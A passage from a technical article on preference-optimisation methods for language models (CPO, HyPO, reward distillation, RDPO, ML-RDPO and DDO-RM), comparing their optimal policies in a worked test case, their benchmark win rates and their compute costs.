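CPO requires the implicit reward gap to exceed a margin, which is larger when the reference policy assigns the responses low probability. The exact derivation of the margin uses the optimal policy's probabilities, but CPO substitutes the reference policy's. The paper proves that a large enough γ makes the policy favour the preferred response in every pair.

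That guarantee assumes that the same response wins every comparison of a pair. In the test case, the formula gives a minimum γ of 0.12, which should raise the preferred response's probability to one half. When 30% of the labels favour the other response, their margins act in the opposite direction, and minimising the loss gives a probability of only 0.38. Reaching one half takes a γ of about 0.17. The reciprocals also become very large for long responses. If a 200-token answer has an average probability of one half per token, the reciprocal of its total probability is about 10⁶⁰, and a margin of that size would overwhelm the comparison. The paper offers a constant margin as an approximation but recommends the full formula.

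Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, propose a simpler change, which they call HyPO. It treats the reference as neutral whenever it favours the rejected response:

−log σ(β[log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)) − max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]).

Their reason is the size of the training steps. Suppose β = 1, the reference's log-odds for the preferred response are −3, and training has raised the policy's to −1. DPO weights the pair's gradient by σ(−2), or about 0.12, because the policy has already improved considerably on the reference. HyPO weights it by σ(1), or about 0.73, because the policy still prefers the wrong response.

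The table gives each method's exact solution in the test case.

| Method | Probability of the preferred response |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 |
| Exact RLHF and DPO, β = 1 | 0.21 |
| HyPO, β = 1 | 0.60 |
| EXPO, λ close to 0 | 0.70 |
| CPO, β = 1 and γ = 0.25 | 0.71 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.998 |

HyPO raises the probability of the preferred response only to 0.60 because it clips the reference only in the 70% of comparisons where the reference disagrees with the rater. In the others, the reference keeps its full influence. All three alternatives make the preferred response the more likely one, but they score worse than the reference on the RLHF objective at β = 1. With rewards of log(7/3) and 0, the penalised reward is 0.08 for the reference, 0.13 for the RLHF optimum and −0.44 for a policy that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.70. These methods target a different policy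 from RLHF's, so they don't recover the RLHF policy more faithfully than DPO does.

These methods also share DPO's problem with a limited policy class. In the three-response example, the reference is uniform, so HyPO has nothing to clip and is identical to DPO. CPO adds the same margin to every comparison, and EXPO fits the same log-odds as DPO with β = 1. When training starts from the reference, all of them begin to lower the average reward at the same imbalance in pair counts as DPO does.

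The benchmark results are better than this analysis might lead one to expect, because the benchmarks measure answer quality, not closeness to the RLHF optimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* compared CPO with DPO and with SimPO, which uses no reference policy. All three methods were used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on labels from a reward model, and the figures are win rates.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
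|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 23.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 25.2% | 26.6% | 32.6% |

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, CPO's 90% interval overlaps with SimPO's but not with DPO's. The leads on AlpacaEval are small. CPO's advantage was much larger when the researchers first damaged the reference by training it on rejected responses from part of the data. When they used 20% of the data for this, CPO scored 27.6% after length correction and DPO scored 17.2%. With 40%, the scores were 24.3% and 16.0%. CPO is therefore most useful with a poor reference, which developers can often avoid. CPO's performance also depends on γ. Its length-corrected score was 34.0% at the chosen value of 0.25 and 26.3% at 0.15, under a newer judge than the one used for the table. The researchers measured this sensitivity on the same benchmark that they use to compare methods.

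Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four models and two benchmarks. That version combines clipping with a stronger reference, already trained with SimPO, and an additional fixed margin. In their ablation on Llama 3, the full method led DPO by 8.9 points on average, and removing both additions reduced the lead by 4.2 points, so clipping accounts for a little over half of it. In a test where only the clipping differed, HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons, and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the preferred response the higher probability rose from 55.9% to 60.4%.

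The two papers differ on how well clipping works. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* includes a clipped reference as a baseline, which scored 23.9% after length correction, against 34.0% for CPO. Yet the same paper derives a second method, E-CPOC, from a hard constraint on the ranking of each pair, and the loss for E-CPOC is algebraically identical to the smoothed form of HyPO's. The researchers have not tested E-CPOC, so their only evidence on this kind of loss is the baseline's weak result.

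Neither method adds much computation. CPO calculates its margins once, before training, and HyPO's training time was within 1% of DPO's in a run of about seven hours. The main risk is mislabelled data. When a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, DPO makes a weaker update, which limits the damage. HyPO removes that protection, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Bringing back a reward signal

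A label records which response won but not by how much. Reward distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed, supplies the missing size from a reward model. A trained reward model r̂ scores both responses, and the policy learns to match the difference. In the form that Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, give, the loss for a pair is

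([r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)] − [r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l)])².

The target is finite even if the data contain only one label for each pair, so the policy has no incentive to widen the gap without limit. The policy still defines an implicit reward, but training fits it to a separate reward model instead of inferring it from choices. Developers have to train or obtain that model and run it once over the dataset. Policy training takes about as much compute as DPO.

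Viano and colleagues combine such ratings with the raters' choices. Write Δ_θ for the implicit reward gap of a pair and Δ_r̂ for the gap between its ratings. Rating DPO (RDPO) uses the loss

−log σ(Δ_θ − (β/β₁)Δ_r̂),

where a smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. A second method, ML-RDPO, treats each rating gap as the true gap plus Gaussian noise of variance V, and minimises

−log σ(Δ_θ) + (Δ_r̂ − Δ_θ)²/(2V).

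The ML-RDPO loss is the DPO loss plus the distillation loss. RDPO needs a rating gap for every compared pair, whereas ML-RDPO can use preference choices and ratings collected on different prompts and responses.

Ratings help most when reward gaps are large, because choices then carry little information. At a gap of 5, raters choose the better response 99.3% of the time, and estimating the gap to a given precision takes about 38 times as many comparisons as when the gap is near zero. The known error bounds for DPO grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. Viano and colleagues prove bounds for their methods without this exponential factor, provided the ratings are accurate enough. They assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every bounded reward, which excludes misspecification.

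RDPO also changes the optimal policy, which becomes proportional to π_ref exp(r*/β + r̂/β₁), so the same reward enters twice when the ratings are accurate. In the test case with β = β₁ = 1, RDPO gives the preferred response a probability of 0.38, the same as DPO at β = 0.5. Some of RDPO's lead over DPO at equal β could therefore come from a weaker effective KL penalty.

In experiments with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting models, and ML-RDPO came second. Both did better than DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use no ratings, and better than reward distillation, which uses only ratings. Viano and colleagues tried five values of β₁ and of V on one model and reused the best for the other two, so the methods required only modest tuning. The need for ratings is a larger drawback, because datasets of human choices usually lack them, although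 UltraFeedback includes them.

DDO-RM goes further towards two-stage RLHF. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, start with a reward model and a set of candidate responses to each prompt. Let p_i be the current policy's probability for candidate i, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities add up to one. The method builds a target distribution

q_i ∝ p_i exp(η r̂(x, y_i)/τ)

and trains the policy to match it. In practice the p_i come from average log-probabilities per token, with τ as a temperature and η as a step size. This is the reweighting formula from DPO's derivation, applied to a short list where the normaliser is easy to compute. The current policy takes the place of the reference, so each step is cautious but nothing ties the policy to its starting point. In the test case with η/τ = 1, complete steps would take the preferred response from 0.10 to 0.21, 0.38 and 0.59.

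The three-response example shows when outside reward information can help a limited policy. The table assumes perfect ratings, β = β₁ = 1, η/τ = 1 and pair counts of 5, 5 and 50. The reference policy has an average reward of 1. For DDO-RM, the table gives the result of one complete step.

| Method | θ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward distillation | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| ML-RDPO | 0.40 | 0.90 |
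| RDPO | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| DDO-RM, two candidates at a time | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| DDO-RM, all three candidates | −0.68 | 1.28 |

Methods that fit the policy to pairs still fail when the rewards are known exactly, because the policy cannot match all the reward gaps at once and the most common pair has the most influence on the fit. RDPO does worst because its target gaps are twice as large. DDO-RM avoids this failure when it uses all three candidates together, because its result then doesn't depend on the pair counts. With two candidates at a time, its first step minimises the same loss as DPO with exact preference probabilities.

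The published experiment used two candidates per prompt, so it did not test this advantage. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback with three random seeds. The policy ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly with DDO-RM and 52.4% with DPO, compared with 50% for guessing. They call the result preliminary and note that DPO had no access to the reward model. A fairer comparison would be with PPO using the same reward model.

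DDO-RM's resource requirements also lie between those of DPO and RLHF. It avoids the separate reference gradients that make AuxDPO memory-intensive, but the policy has to process every candidate, so eight candidates per prompt would take roughly four times the computation of a pair. The candidates must also be generated and scored. Because the target depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, a badly scaled reward model can produce a poor target even when it ranks every candidate correctly.
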